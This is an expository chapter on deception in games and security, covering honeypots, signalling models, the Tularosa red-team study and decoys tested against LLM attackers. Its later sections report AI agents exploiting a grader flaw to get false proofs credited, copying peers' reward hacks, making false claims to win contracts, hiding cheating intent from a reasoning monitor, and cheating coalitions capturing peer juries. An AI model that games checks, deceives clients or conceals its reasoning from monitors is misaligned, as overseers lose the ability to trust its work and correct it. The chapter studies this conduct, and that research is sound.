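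A customer who knows that his agent is spoofing and lets it continue has arguably adopted its plan. A customer who never checks what his agent is doing is probably only reckless, and since recklessness is not enough to prove spoofing, he has a reason not to check. A broader CFTC rule against manipulative schemes does cover recklessness, but LexBlog notes that it also assumes a person with a state of mind. The duty to supervise, which JPMorgan failed to meet, avoids this problem because a regulator can prove a breach without proving that anyone meant to spoof. But the duty applies to firms registered with the CFTC, not to a customer trading through an agent at home.

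## Decoy computers: deception used by the defender

People who defend computer networks often use deception against attackers. One example is a honeypot, a machine that looks like an ordinary part of a network but exists only to attract attackers. Honest users have no reason to access it, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. The defender can then study the intruder's methods while the intruder wastes time on the decoy.

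The defender uses deception because an intruder often knows more than she does. He can spend months inside a network, learning its layout, before anyone notices him. Decoys make some of what he learns false. The law generally lets people put decoys on their own networks but not break into someone else's computer.

Honeypots vary in how much they let an intruder do. *OllamaDrama* (2026) distinguishes low-interaction honeypots, which imitate only the basics of a service, from medium-interaction ones, which do part of what the real service does, and high-interaction ones, which are full working systems. A more complete system is more convincing, but it gives an intruder who takes it over more to misuse. In *SoK*, Bridges and Mitchell (2025) describe this trade-off as a long-standing problem that language models seemed likely to solve, since a model can imitate a system's replies.

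*A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) divides defensive deception into six types. Two of them create a specific false belief. "Honey-x" does this with honeypots and similar bait, and in attacker engagement the defender misleads an intruder over a long period. The other four hide something true. Perturbation adds noise to private data, and obfuscation buries real information among useless information, as a browser extension does when it sends random search queries. Moving target defence keeps changing a network's configuration. Mixing sends many people's messages through shared servers so that nobody can tell who sent which.

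### A disguise that can leak

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector that sometimes exposes a false message directly, which nothing does in the signalling games described so far. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) sets out the game in four steps.

First, chance decides whether a system is a honeypot or a real "production" system, and only the defender knows which. Second, the defender makes the system look active or quiet. Production systems are naturally active because people use them, and honeypots are quiet, so an active honeypot and a quiet production system are both in disguise. Third, the detector may raise an alarm. The detector could be software, or just the attacker noticing that a mouse moves too regularly. Fourth, the attacker updates his belief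 and either attacks or withdraws. He wants to attack production systems and avoid honeypots, and the defender wants the opposite.

In the paper's main example, the detector has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 30 per cent. By attacking instead of withdrawing, the attacker gains 15 if the system is real and loses 22 if it is a honeypot. He should therefore attack whenever the probability of a honeypot is below 15/(15 + 22), or about 41 per cent.

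Suppose that 10 systems out of 100 are honeypots and that the defender makes all 100 look active. The attacker's detector flags nine of the honeypots and 27 of the 90 production systems. Because honeypots are so rare, a flagged system has only a 9/36, or 25 per cent, chance of being one. The attacker therefore does best to attack it anyway, so the detector has no effect on what he does.

With 28 honeypots, 54 per cent of flagged systems would be honeypots, and the attacker would withdraw from any flagged system. The defender would then have a reason to stop disguising her honeypots. A disguised honeypot escapes the alarm, and so attracts an attack, only 10 per cent of the time. An undisguised, quiet one sets off a false alarm 30 per cent of the time, which makes the attacker suspect a production system in disguise. But if every honeypot were quiet and every production system active, the attacker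 could tell them apart by their activity alone.

In equilibrium, the defender therefore randomises, leaving 47 per cent of honeypots quiet and disguising 9 per cent of production systems. The table shows what the attacker would see among 1,000 systems, 280 of them honeypots.

| What the attacker sees | Production systems | Honeypots | How often he attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, no alarm | 459 | 15 | Always |
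| Active, alarm | 197 | 134 | 1 time in 6 |
| Quiet, alarm | 58 | 39 | 5 times in 6 |
| Quiet, no alarm | 6 | 92 | Never |

After an alarm, the probability of a honeypot is 41 per cent whether the system looks active or quiet. The attacker breaks even at that probability, so he is willing to randomise too. Overall, he attacks 75 per cent of production systems and 25 per cent of honeypots.

Game theorists call this a partially separating equilibrium, because a system's appearance only partly reveals what it is. A pooling equilibrium, in which all systems look alike, occurs here when fewer than 19 per cent of systems are honeypots or more than 67 per cent are. The attacker attacks every system in the first case and none in the second. A separating equilibrium, in which appearance fully reveals what a system is, is impossible because the defender would gain by swapping the two disguises.

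The kind of error a detector makes also affects how honest the defender is. Suppose the attacker's two kinds of mistake are equally bad for him. In the partially separating equilibrium, the defender shows three quarters of her systems as they really are with the detector above. A detector with a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent is equally good by one common measure, the difference between the two rates, but with it she disguises three quarters of them. This second detector misses more disguises and raises fewer false alarms about undisguised systems, so disguise becomes the better way to mislead him.

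### When a better detector helps the deceiver

In the earlier network with ten honeypots, the attacker might improve his detector so that its false-positive rate falls from 30 to 10 per cent. It would then flag nine honeypots and only nine production systems. Because half of the flagged systems would be honeypots, he would withdraw from all 18. He would attack 81 production systems instead of 90, and one honeypot instead of ten.

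The defender has lost nine visits to her honeypots, but nine of her production systems have escaped attack. She gains overall if an attack on a production system hurts her more than a visit to a honeypot helps her. The attacker's total rises from 1,130 to 1,193. Both can gain because the game is not zero-sum.

Pawlick and colleagues find the same effect in their own calculations when 10 per cent of systems are honeypots. When 40 per cent are honeypots, the defender does best against the worst detector. They conclude that defenders should not always try to remove every clue that a system is a decoy, since clues can make an attacker more cautious about the whole network.

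This advice depends heavily on payoffs taken from earlier models, which nobody has measured. If the attacker lost 50 instead of 22 by attacking a honeypot, he would withdraw from flagged systems even with the original detector, and the improvement would no longer save any production systems. The model also assumes that disguise is free. In a version described in Pawlick and colleagues' survey, disguises cost money, and the two kinds of system sometimes look different, so the attacker can tell them apart. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, likewise find that when larger lies reduce the liar's payoff more, the target can work out the truth for part of the range of possible secrets.

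### Players with different pictures of the game

The attacker in this model knows how common honeypots are and is unsure only about which systems are honeypots. An attacker who has never considered decoys misunderstands the game itself. This situation can be modeled as a hypergame, in which the players have different understandings of the game they are in. A deceived player in a hypergame may reason perfectly, unlike Crawford's believers, and still go wrong because he starts from false beliefs about the game.

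*Deceptive Labeling* (Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two players move along a graph, a set of numbered positions joined by lines. The deceiver wins if play ever reaches position 5. The target tries to stop her from winning, but he wrongly thinks her goal is position 2, and she knows he thinks so.

At position 4, the target must move to 3 or 5. Moving to 3 would keep him safe, but he believes he would lose because she could then move from 3 to 2, so he moves to 5 and loses.

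Suppose instead that play is at position 3 and it is the deceiver's turn. She would like to move to 4, where the target would make his mistake. But he thinks she could win at once by moving to 2, so a move to 4 would seem irrational to him and reveal that his picture was wrong. A strategy is *stealthy* if every move looks rational in the target's picture, at least until the deceiver reaches a position from which she can win whatever he does.

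Without deception, she can force a win only from positions 5, 6 and 7. With a stealthy strategy, she can also force a win from position 4. If the target chooses at random among moves that look equally good to him, she will eventually win from every reachable position.

A deceiver who wants to stay undetected has the most freedom when her target is confident. If he believes he has already won, he thinks no move can help her, so none of her moves can look irrational to him. If he thinks she is winning, she has to play as a winner would. A defender who plants a fake customer database as a honeypot should therefore guard it as she would a real one, because an intruder who finds it wide open may wonder why.

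The deceiver may also have a move that the target doesn't know about. Shi, Han and Fu (2023), in *Quantitative Planning with Action Deception in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, study when she should start using it, with a simplified football match as their example. Once she starts playing to exploit the hidden move, she may make even her ordinary moves more or less often than the target expects, so he may become suspicious before he sees the hidden one. Nobody can predict what he will do when he knows that something is wrong but not what, so Shi and colleagues calculate only a minimum value for the deception.

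### The Tularosa study

Real attackers may or may not suspect decoys, and experimenters can compare the two cases by warning only some attackers. In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues (2019) describe such an experiment with red teamers, professionals who attack networks to find their weaknesses. Each had a full day to explore a copy of the same simulated network of 50 real machines. Some participants' copies also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines would but resisted every attack. Some participants with decoys, and some without, read a warning that there might be deception on the network.

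Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues reported the results in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021). The analysis included 123 of the 139 participants. EternalBlue, in the table, is an attack on a well-known Windows flaw that the experimenters had left open on several machines.

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
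|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported (average) | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue attacks detected on real machines (average) | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Participants seen taking valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The decoys held the attackers back. Participants who faced them reported far fewer successes, although the difference in stolen files narrowly missed the usual level of statistical significance. Of their commands that named a machine's address, 52 per cent named a decoy, about what they would get by choosing at random between 50 real machines and 50 decoys. Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, so a defender watching the alarms would have had time to react.

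Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suggest that decoys may work better when attackers know about them. Warned participants set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for unwarned participants, apparently because they went looking for the deception. Warned participants also aimed their main attack tool at twice as many decoys as unwarned participants did.

The evidence for this second claim is weaker. Only 11 of the warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned. The researchers interpret this as slower progress, but some of the warned participants may simply have learned to leave suspicious machines alone. The researchers also compared the groups on many measures and left out non-significant comparisons for lack of space, so the favourable results are less convincing. A safer conclusion is that a vague warning did not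 make the decoys useless.

A warning without any decoys had no statistically significant effect, though some participants blamed their failures on deception that did not exist. One complained that the network was "filled with deception". Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and he also took several real machines for fakes, reporting that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot".

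The attackers faced no consequences if the defenders noticed them, and they had only a day, whereas over half of them said their usual engagements last a week or more. More time would probably have helped them recognise the decoys, but the decoys were very simple, and better ones might have fooled them for longer.

A second experiment, *The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues, 2020), tested a different technique, in which a computer gives false answers to an intruder's commands. The deception stopped some participants from completing a data theft, and those who did complete it took longer than participants who faced no deception.

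### Automated attackers

Language models can now break into systems with little human help, and researchers have tested decoys against them. *Perry* (2025) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the attacker. The model stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of 30 trials with various arrangements of them. If decoys made no difference, both successes would fall in the ten trials without decoys about 6 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence that decoys prevent theft. The evidence of distraction is stronger, because the model sent about 90 per cent of its commands to decoys. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far less capable than the models of late 2026, so these results may not apply to them.

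In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) asked how much decoys add once the defender has fixed the real weakness. The target was a set of records, and a page on the same system leaked the key to them. In a first test, a small model ignored every decoy, read the real key and took the records in six requests. It had no reason to explore the decoys once it had found the key.

Ghifiardi then put a "canary" key where the leak had been, as bait. The key opens nothing and raises an alarm when anyone uses it. An even smaller model attacked 20 times under each of three conditions.

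| Defence | Records stolen | Attacker identified and blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Leak left open | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak replaced with canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Ghifiardi concludes that closing the leak prevented theft and that the bait provided detection. But the experiment could not have shown whether the bait also prevented theft, because closing the leak had already stopped it completely. Decoys should matter more when a network has weaknesses its owner doesn't know about, because they can help her identify and block an intruder before he finds those weaknesses.

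*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model plans decoys from an application's source code. The system redirects any client it confirms as an attacker to an isolated copy of the application, where the attack can continue harmlessly. In the experiments that tracked both the real applications and the copies, attackers compromised none of the real applications when decoys were in use, and all their confirmed successes were against copies.

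These results may not last as attackers learn about decoys. *Rouxii* (2026) reports that decoys are much less effective against an AI attacker that knows how to reason about them. The Tularosa participants gained little from being warned, but they were told only that there might be deception. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues expected decoys to be less effective against attackers with more detailed information, such as which product the defender uses and how she has set it up. An attacker who learns to recognise a widely used decoy can also tell others.

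### Honest users who take the bait

A honeypot is a good test for intruders only if honest users leave it alone. People mostly do, because they know which systems they need for their work, but AI agents are less predictable. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an agent with legitimate access had the correct key in its instructions but still looked at the page with the canary key, used that key instead, and lost its access.

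This was a single run with a small model, so it is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen, but even a low rate could matter on a busy network. Suppose one client in 10,000 is an intruder, the intruder always takes the bait, and one honest client in 1,000 does too. About ten honest clients would then set off the alarm for every intruder, much as a doping test can flag more clean athletes than dopers when doping is rare. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating the use of bait as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding in ways that are easy to reverse. The system in these tests blocked only the client that had used the key, and only for 15 minutes.

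## AI agents that cheated and AI agents that reported them

In an experiment that Google DeepMind published in September 2026, 100 AI agents worked as a research team. AI agents are language models that can use tools and work through a task by themselves. Some agents on the team found a way to get credit for false mathematical proofs, and others reported the cheaters. These cheaters were insiders, unlike the intruding programs in the decoy experiments. The agents also had instructions not to cheat, whereas a model that plays a werewolf lies because the game gives it that role.

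### Twenty-seven minutes

The technology site tbreak reports that Davide Paglieri and five co-authors posted their paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, on 3 September. Clark (2026) describes the experiment in *Import AI 472*. The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and shared a list of 71 conjectures, ranging from simple to unsolved. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and a grading program decided which proofs passed. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof that passed. They could also send complaints to the organisers, but nobody monitored these during the run.

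The instructions warned that any attempt to get round the grader "will be detected and your submission will be rejected with zero credit". Constantin (2026) points out in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that only the grader enforced this.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 of the problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader, and within 27 minutes the team had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Nine agents used the flaw readily and five more used it after hesitating, which together make up the reported 14 per cent of all 100 agents. Another 24 refused to use it and protested. The remaining 62 never learned of it, so 37 per cent of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw used it.

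Some agents that saw false proofs enter the library decided that the rule's warning was a bluff. The warning was that *any* attempt to cheat would be detected, so one accepted cheat was enough to refute it. A warning that the organisers would audit the library later, as sports bodies retest old samples, would have been harder to refute.

One of the protesting agents filed bug reports, demanded disqualifications and wrote in its journal that it would stop proving until integrity was restored. Another posted "This conference is a sham!" on the public board. None of this stopped the cheating, because the agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it.

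### When reporting stops the spread

Suppose that a false proof earns an agent 1 if it stands and costs it a penalty of p if a peer's report leads the organisers to reject it. Honest work on the same problem is worth h on average. If r is the chance that a report leads to rejection, cheating pays when

(1 − r) − rp > h

or, equivalently, when r is less than (1 − h)/(1 + p). The DeepMind rule threatened only a loss of credit, so p was zero. If h is 0.2, reports would then have to succeed 80 per cent of the time to deter cheating. With a penalty of 3, they would have to succeed only 20 per cent of the time. In the actual run r was zero, so the agents had nothing to lose.

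Cheating by some agents also makes it more attractive to others. A problem left the list once any agent "solved" it, so every false proof reduced what honest agents could still earn. According to Clark, some agents gave up on honest work after cheaters repeatedly took the problems they were working on. In the model, this lowers h. An athlete who dopes because she thinks her rivals do is in a similar position.

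Reports can also help by removing a false proof before other agents copy it. Suppose agents open the proof one at a time, and each copies it with probability c or reports it with probability w. The organisers act on a share a of the reports, and remove the proof at once when they do. On average, c/(aw) agents will copy it before it disappears. The cheating dies out if each false proof leads to fewer than one more, which means that

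c < aw

If the organisers act on every report, cheating stops spreading as long as reporters outnumber copiers. In the DeepMind run, 24 agents protested and 13 followed the first cheater. At that ratio, each false proof would lead to about 0.54 more if the organisers acted on every report, and they could stop the spread by acting on just over 54 per cent of reports. They acted on none during the run, so even many more reporters would have made no difference.

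The speed of removal also matters. If two more agents open the proof between the decisive report and its removal, they add about 0.7 copies on average. That raises the total to 1.24, so the cheating spreads again. These figures are rough because some agents both cheated and reported the flaw. Agents also spread the method by private message, which removing a proof would not prevent.

AI agents can still copy a cheat that has been marked as rejected, because seeing it shows them how to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code for problems with one faulty test, which correct code failed and only forbidden code could pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone, but 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When a note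 added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell only from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the team's record cheated too.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but much less once a cheat had been accepted. After one warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record contained no verdict on the cheat they had seen, compared with 82 per cent if the record listed it as accepted. Repeating the warning reduced cheating further. In a test with one planted cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after two warnings.

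The copying rate also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. In a small experiment in *The Troy Moment* (2026), the models Fable and Sol did not copy a peer's forbidden edit, whether or not the peer had been punished. Fable often treated an unpunished violation as a trap. But Vaid also cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so such rankings may depend on the task.

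DeepMind has since tested agents that can enforce the rules themselves. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) describes a follow-up paper, posted on 4 December, with more than 200 simulations. Without enforcement, 44 to 50 per cent of the proofs were fraudulent. When agents could enforce the rules, they retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and punished no honest agents.

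Dishonest agents can also use these powers. A coalition of about half the agents could take over the juries that decided on punishments and expel honest agents. If juries had five randomly chosen members and decided by majority, a coalition of 14 per cent, the share that cheated in the first experiment, would control about 2 per cent of juries. A coalition of 30 per cent would control about 16 per cent, and one of 50 per cent would control half. Each expulsion of an honest agent would increase the coalition's share. Independent juries and agents with a designated police role resisted such takeovers better.

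### False claims to win work

The cheating mathematicians only had to get past a grading program, but agents in another experiment had to persuade a client to hire them. The Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen (2026) included the second experiment in *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, which reviews at least 20 studies and evaluations of agents that ran on Chinese models.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents compete for a contract. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer can build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. A senior developer can finish in 10 days but needs at least $6,500. Each agent has access only to its own true abilities and costs, and the client sees only the agents' messages.

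The instructions told the agents to emphasise their strengths and persuade the client, but did not mention deception. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 each made at least one false claim in 88 per cent of sessions, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84 per cent. The rates for three American models were between 86 and 94 per cent.

The contest encouraged false claims in several ways. The agents' only goal was to win, and in scenarios like the online shop, neither could honestly offer everything the client wanted. The client, played by GPT-4o, had instructions to consider whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements, but it could not verify those promises. The session ended when the client chose, so the winner never had to deliver anything. Farrell and Rabin's job applicant can face the same incentive. A sceptical client would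 discount such promises, but this client's instructions made it much like Crawford's believers.

A penalty clause would make the false promise unprofitable. The junior developer's profit is at most $1,500, and he would deliver seven days late, so a late fee of $220 a day would cost him $1,540.

Permission to lie seems to have mattered less. When the instructions explicitly allowed deception, 90 to 98 per cent of sessions contained a false claim, only slightly more than before. Without that explicit permission, the share was still 80 to 92 per cent in debates where the agents could cross-examine each other. The rival could look for inconsistencies, but it did not know the truth. Ying and colleagues did not vary the other features one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most.

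They also let each agent review a session, including whether it had won, and rewrite its own strategy once. Baptista and Chen report that the share of turns containing a false claim then rose by 12 to 20 percentage points for the three Chinese models; Qwen's share, for example, rose from 52 to 68 per cent. The share of sessions with at least one false claim was already so high that it rose by only 4 to 8 points.

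The agents won much more often after revising their strategies, but this result is hard to interpret. Before the revision, the two bidders' win rates never added up to more than 16 per cent, although the client was supposed to choose one of them.

Ying and colleagues also conclude that honest strategies are fragile because they transfer poorly to new scenarios. This is a weak test of honesty because the agents advised to be honest also had instructions that allowed deception, and they still made false claims in about 40 per cent of their turns.

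### Deception or a badly specified score

AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" for earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the score is calculated. *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes this from deception, which works by manipulating beliefs, but notes that reward hacking can lead to deception. A critic could say that the agents in both experiments were merely optimising badly specified scores, since the grader rewarded whatever passed and the client rewarded the best promise.

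Both kinds of behaviour can be deceptive in Sobel's sense, whatever the sender's motive. The dispute is over the stronger claim that the agent chose its action *because* it would mislead someone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a misleading output alone does not establish this. For example, a model may repeat a common misconception because its training makes that answer likely.

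It is also hard to tell what a model believes, which matters for deciding whether it has lied. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that when researchers try to change a model's beliefs in an experiment, they may only get it to play a role.

Sobel's definition of a bluff suggests a test that depends less on inferring the model's intentions. Researchers could tell the agent that the receiver already knows the truth, while leaving the rewards unchanged. An agent pursuing only the score should continue as long as the action is still rewarded, whereas one that relies on the receiver's false belief should stop or try something else.

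The DeepMind cheating looks more like score-seeking. A false proof earned credit when a program accepted it, whether or not any person believed it. The cheaters' proofs were in a library that every agent could read, and some cheaters told the organisers how to fix the flaw, so they could hardly have expected to mislead the organisers for long.

The bidding agents' claims look more like deception, because a promise to finish in 14 days wins the contract only if the client believes it. The agents also seem to have known that their claims were false. In one part of the experiment, Ying and colleagues classified the agents' written reflections and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had chosen to deceive in 80 per cent of turns and Qwen in 60 per cent. When the agents assessed their own statements, those that had not been encouraged to deceive identified as deceptive every statement that the experiment's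 auditor, another copy of GPT-4o, had judged deceptive. With encouragement, Gemini identified only 67 per cent of them and Qwen 70 per cent. These results are good evidence that most of the false claims were not mistakes, but weaker evidence of a general willingness to deceive, because this part of the experiment explicitly allowed deception.

A third possibility is that an agent thinks the cheat is allowed. Vaid gave some agents an extra sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents that worked alone and received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that worked in teams without it. Neither group had seen anyone else cheat. The instructions still forbade the cheat, but some agents may have taken the sentence as permission.

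One of Vaid's experiments comes close to the test that Sobel's definition suggests. The record included a note that the test was faulty, so agents could see that someone already knew about the flaw. Copying fell from 86 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna therefore behaved more like a pure score-seeker. GPT-4.1's response is harder to explain, because the note could have made it think either that cheating was no longer allowed or that cheaters would no longer get away with it.

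Concealment is better evidence of deception, since hiding a cheat is useful only if someone might otherwise notice it. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who trained agents with a monitor that read their reasoning and penalised signs of cheating. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. Peer reporting could have a similar effect if agents learn from being caught, because other agents won't report a cheat they don't recognise.

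## Detecting a deceiver who reasons more deeply

Deception is especially hard to recognise when the deceiver reasons one step further than its target, because the deceiver can predict what the target will infer from each move. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) propose a way for the target to notice that something is wrong without working out what the deceiver is doing. They tested the method on computer programs playing two simple games.

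### Levels of nested reasoning

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants or intends. In Alon and colleagues' numbering, a level −1 agent has none, and reacts to its opponent's moves as it would to changes in the weather. A level-0 agent works out what its opponent wants, but assumes the opponent is at level −1 and has no beliefs about the level-0 agent. A level-1 agent assumes its opponent is at level 0, and works out what that opponent believes about it. Each higher level models the level below in the same way. Crawford's types also reason in steps, but Alon and colleagues' agents update their beliefs after every move.

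An agent can't model an opponent above its own level. A level-1 opponent's plans depend on its model of the level-0 agent. To predict those plans, the level-0 agent would need a model of that model, which would put it at level 2. To cover every level, an agent would need a model that contained itself.

A level-0 agent therefore has no hypothesis that fits a level-1 opponent. Bayes's rule divides the agent's belief among the hypotheses it has, so some familiar kind of opponent always ends up the most likely, however badly it fits the opponent's actual behavior.

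The agents' calculations follow a framework called an interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or IPOMDP. In the non-interactive version, an agent makes a series of decisions in a world it can't fully see, and updates its beliefs as it observes more. In an IPOMDP, that world includes other agents, so the agent also needs beliefs about what they want and believe. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, explain that these nested beliefs make good plans much harder to compute, and approximate the beliefs by sampling.

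### A deceiver that passes for random

The first experiment used twelve rounds of the ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, the sender keeps the rest; otherwise, both get nothing. The players' motives are mixed, because both gain from agreeing but each wants the larger share.

The level-0 receiver expects one of three simple senders. One makes offers at random. The other two start near zero, raise their offer after a rejection and lower it after an acceptance, but one insists on keeping at least 0.1 and the other at least 0.5. The receiver does best against either of these two by rejecting low offers until they stop rising, and against the random sender by accepting everything, since rejections don't affect later offers.

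A level-1 sender can exploit this by opening with a fairly high offer, which the two insistent senders would rarely make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting them because a random sender is exactly as likely to produce a run of low offers as any other particular run, and the opening offer has already made the other two senders very improbable. The receiver gets about 0.1 a round, whereas a truly random sender would give it 0.5 on average.

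### Two tests and a threat

The receiver has enough information to notice the trick. It collects 0.1 units a round, or 1.2 over the game, and a truly random sender would give that little in fewer than one game in a million. Bayes's rule doesn't reveal this because it only compares the hypotheses with one another. The ℵ (aleph) mechanism also checks whether each hypothesis fits the evidence at all.

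After every round, the receiver updates its beliefs as usual and then runs two tests on each kind of sender it knows about. The first checks whether the offers look typical of that kind. If that kind of sender's offers don't depend on what happened earlier, the receiver can compare how often each offer occurred with how often that kind of sender would be expected to make it. Otherwise, it simulates 200 series of offers and compresses each one with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive data shrinks more, so a series that repeats the offer 0.1 shrinks much more than a series of random offers.

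The second test compares the receiver's total winnings with the totals from simulated games against that kind of sender. An unusually low or unusually high total fails the test.

Once a kind of sender fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. When no kind is left, the receiver stops acting on its beliefs about the opponent and switches to an "out-of-belief" policy. In the ultimatum game, this policy is to reject every remaining offer.

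Rejecting every offer hurts both players, but if the sender is offering 0.1, the receiver gives up only 0.1 a round and the sender loses 0.9. The threat is credible because the receiver carries it out automatically, and the sender can predict this by simulating the receiver. An inspector who commits in advance to a rate of testing deters doping in much the same way.

### How the deceiver adapts

Alon and colleagues assume that the level-1 sender knows exactly how the tests work. The sender still pretends to be random, but it varies its offers so that they don't shrink too much, and makes enough generous ones to keep the receiver's total within the accepted range. Eventually the offers needed to pass the tests are no longer worth making. The sender then makes an offer that sets off the mechanism, which ends the cooperation.

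In one setting of the tests, the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. This doesn't prove that the receiver gained, because the ratio can also fall when both players earn less. Against a sender that insisted on keeping only 0.1, most settings raised the receiver's average above 0.1 a round, and the best one doubled it. Against a sender that insisted on 0.5, the receiver got less than 0.1 at every setting except the most lenient, because the sender quickly set off the mechanism. The sender's winnings fell substantially too, so the mechanism mostly punished this deceiver without helping its victim. It could still deter such senders if they can choose whom to play.

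The deeper agent also keeps some of its advantage. It can predict when it will fail a test, so it can offer as little as the tests allow. If the receiver rejects only totals in the lowest tenth, for example, a sender can pass by giving about 4.6 units over the whole game, compared with a random sender's average of 6. It can also save its worst offers for the end, when the receiver has few rounds left to punish it. But by giving 4.6 units rather than 1.2, the sender gives up much of its gain to look more like a random sender, as the spoofer did when it learned to imitate a market maker.

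### A zero-sum game

The second experiment starts with a random choice between two games. In each of twelve rounds, one player then chooses a row and the other a column. The table shows what the row player wins and the column player loses.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

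The row player may know which game they are playing, but the column player never does. Each sees the other's moves, but neither learns its winnings until the end.

Suppose the row player knows that they are playing game 1. A level −1 row player assumes that the column player chooses at random, so it plays top, which is worth 2 on average compared with 2/3 for bottom. In game 2 it would play bottom. A level-0 column player therefore takes top as a sign of game 1 and plays middle, so it loses nothing.

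A level-1 row player opens with bottom instead. The column player concludes that they are playing game 2, plays left and loses 4. With this trick, the gap between the two players' winnings averaged 7 points a round, close to the maximum of 8.

Playing bottom is risky because the row player loses 2 if the column player plays right. A level-2 column player does this because it expects the trick and works out that they are really playing game 1. The row player assumes its opponent is level-0, so it attributes the unexpected moves to chance and keeps losing 2 a round.

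Alon and colleagues then gave the ℵ mechanism to this row player, a deceiver that the column player was outwitting. The row player could not use the test of winnings because the winnings were hidden, but the first test detected that the column player's moves were very unlike a level-0 opponent's. The out-of-belief policy in this game is to choose the row whose worst outcome is least bad, which is top in game 1. The column player's best reply is middle, which gives both players zero.

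After detection, the row player therefore goes from losing 2 a round to breaking even, and the deeper player loses its advantage. The mechanism works better here than in the ultimatum game because the row player has a safe move that lets it stop the losses without hurting itself.

### The price of vigilance

The mechanism sometimes wrongly flags a sender whose offers really are random. At its most lenient setting, the test of winnings accepted only the middle 80 per cent of simulated totals, so a random sender would fail about one check in five, and the receiver checks after every round. In the games that Alon and colleagues illustrate in detail, the test accepted only the middle 40 per cent, so a random sender would fail more than half of the checks. The chance that the receiver would wrongly break off at some point was a little under one half at the most lenient setting and close to one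 at the strictest.

Even at the lenient setting, the receiver's average winnings from a truly random sender fell from 0.5 to about 0.4 a round. That loss is as large as the best gain against the sender that insisted on 0.1. A receiver that cares only about its own winnings therefore benefits from the mechanism only if at least half of the senders that seem random are deceivers of that kind.

The receiver might do better with a much looser test that rejects only totals in the lowest hundredth. This test would wrongly reject a random sender in at most 12 per cent of games, and a deceiver would still have to give about 3.5 units over a full game to pass.

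Alon and colleagues suggest that an over-sensitive detector of this kind could help explain paranoid and conspiratorial thinking. A person who treats too many ordinary events as anomalies may conclude that someone is deceiving him without having an elaborate theory of what the deceiver is thinking.

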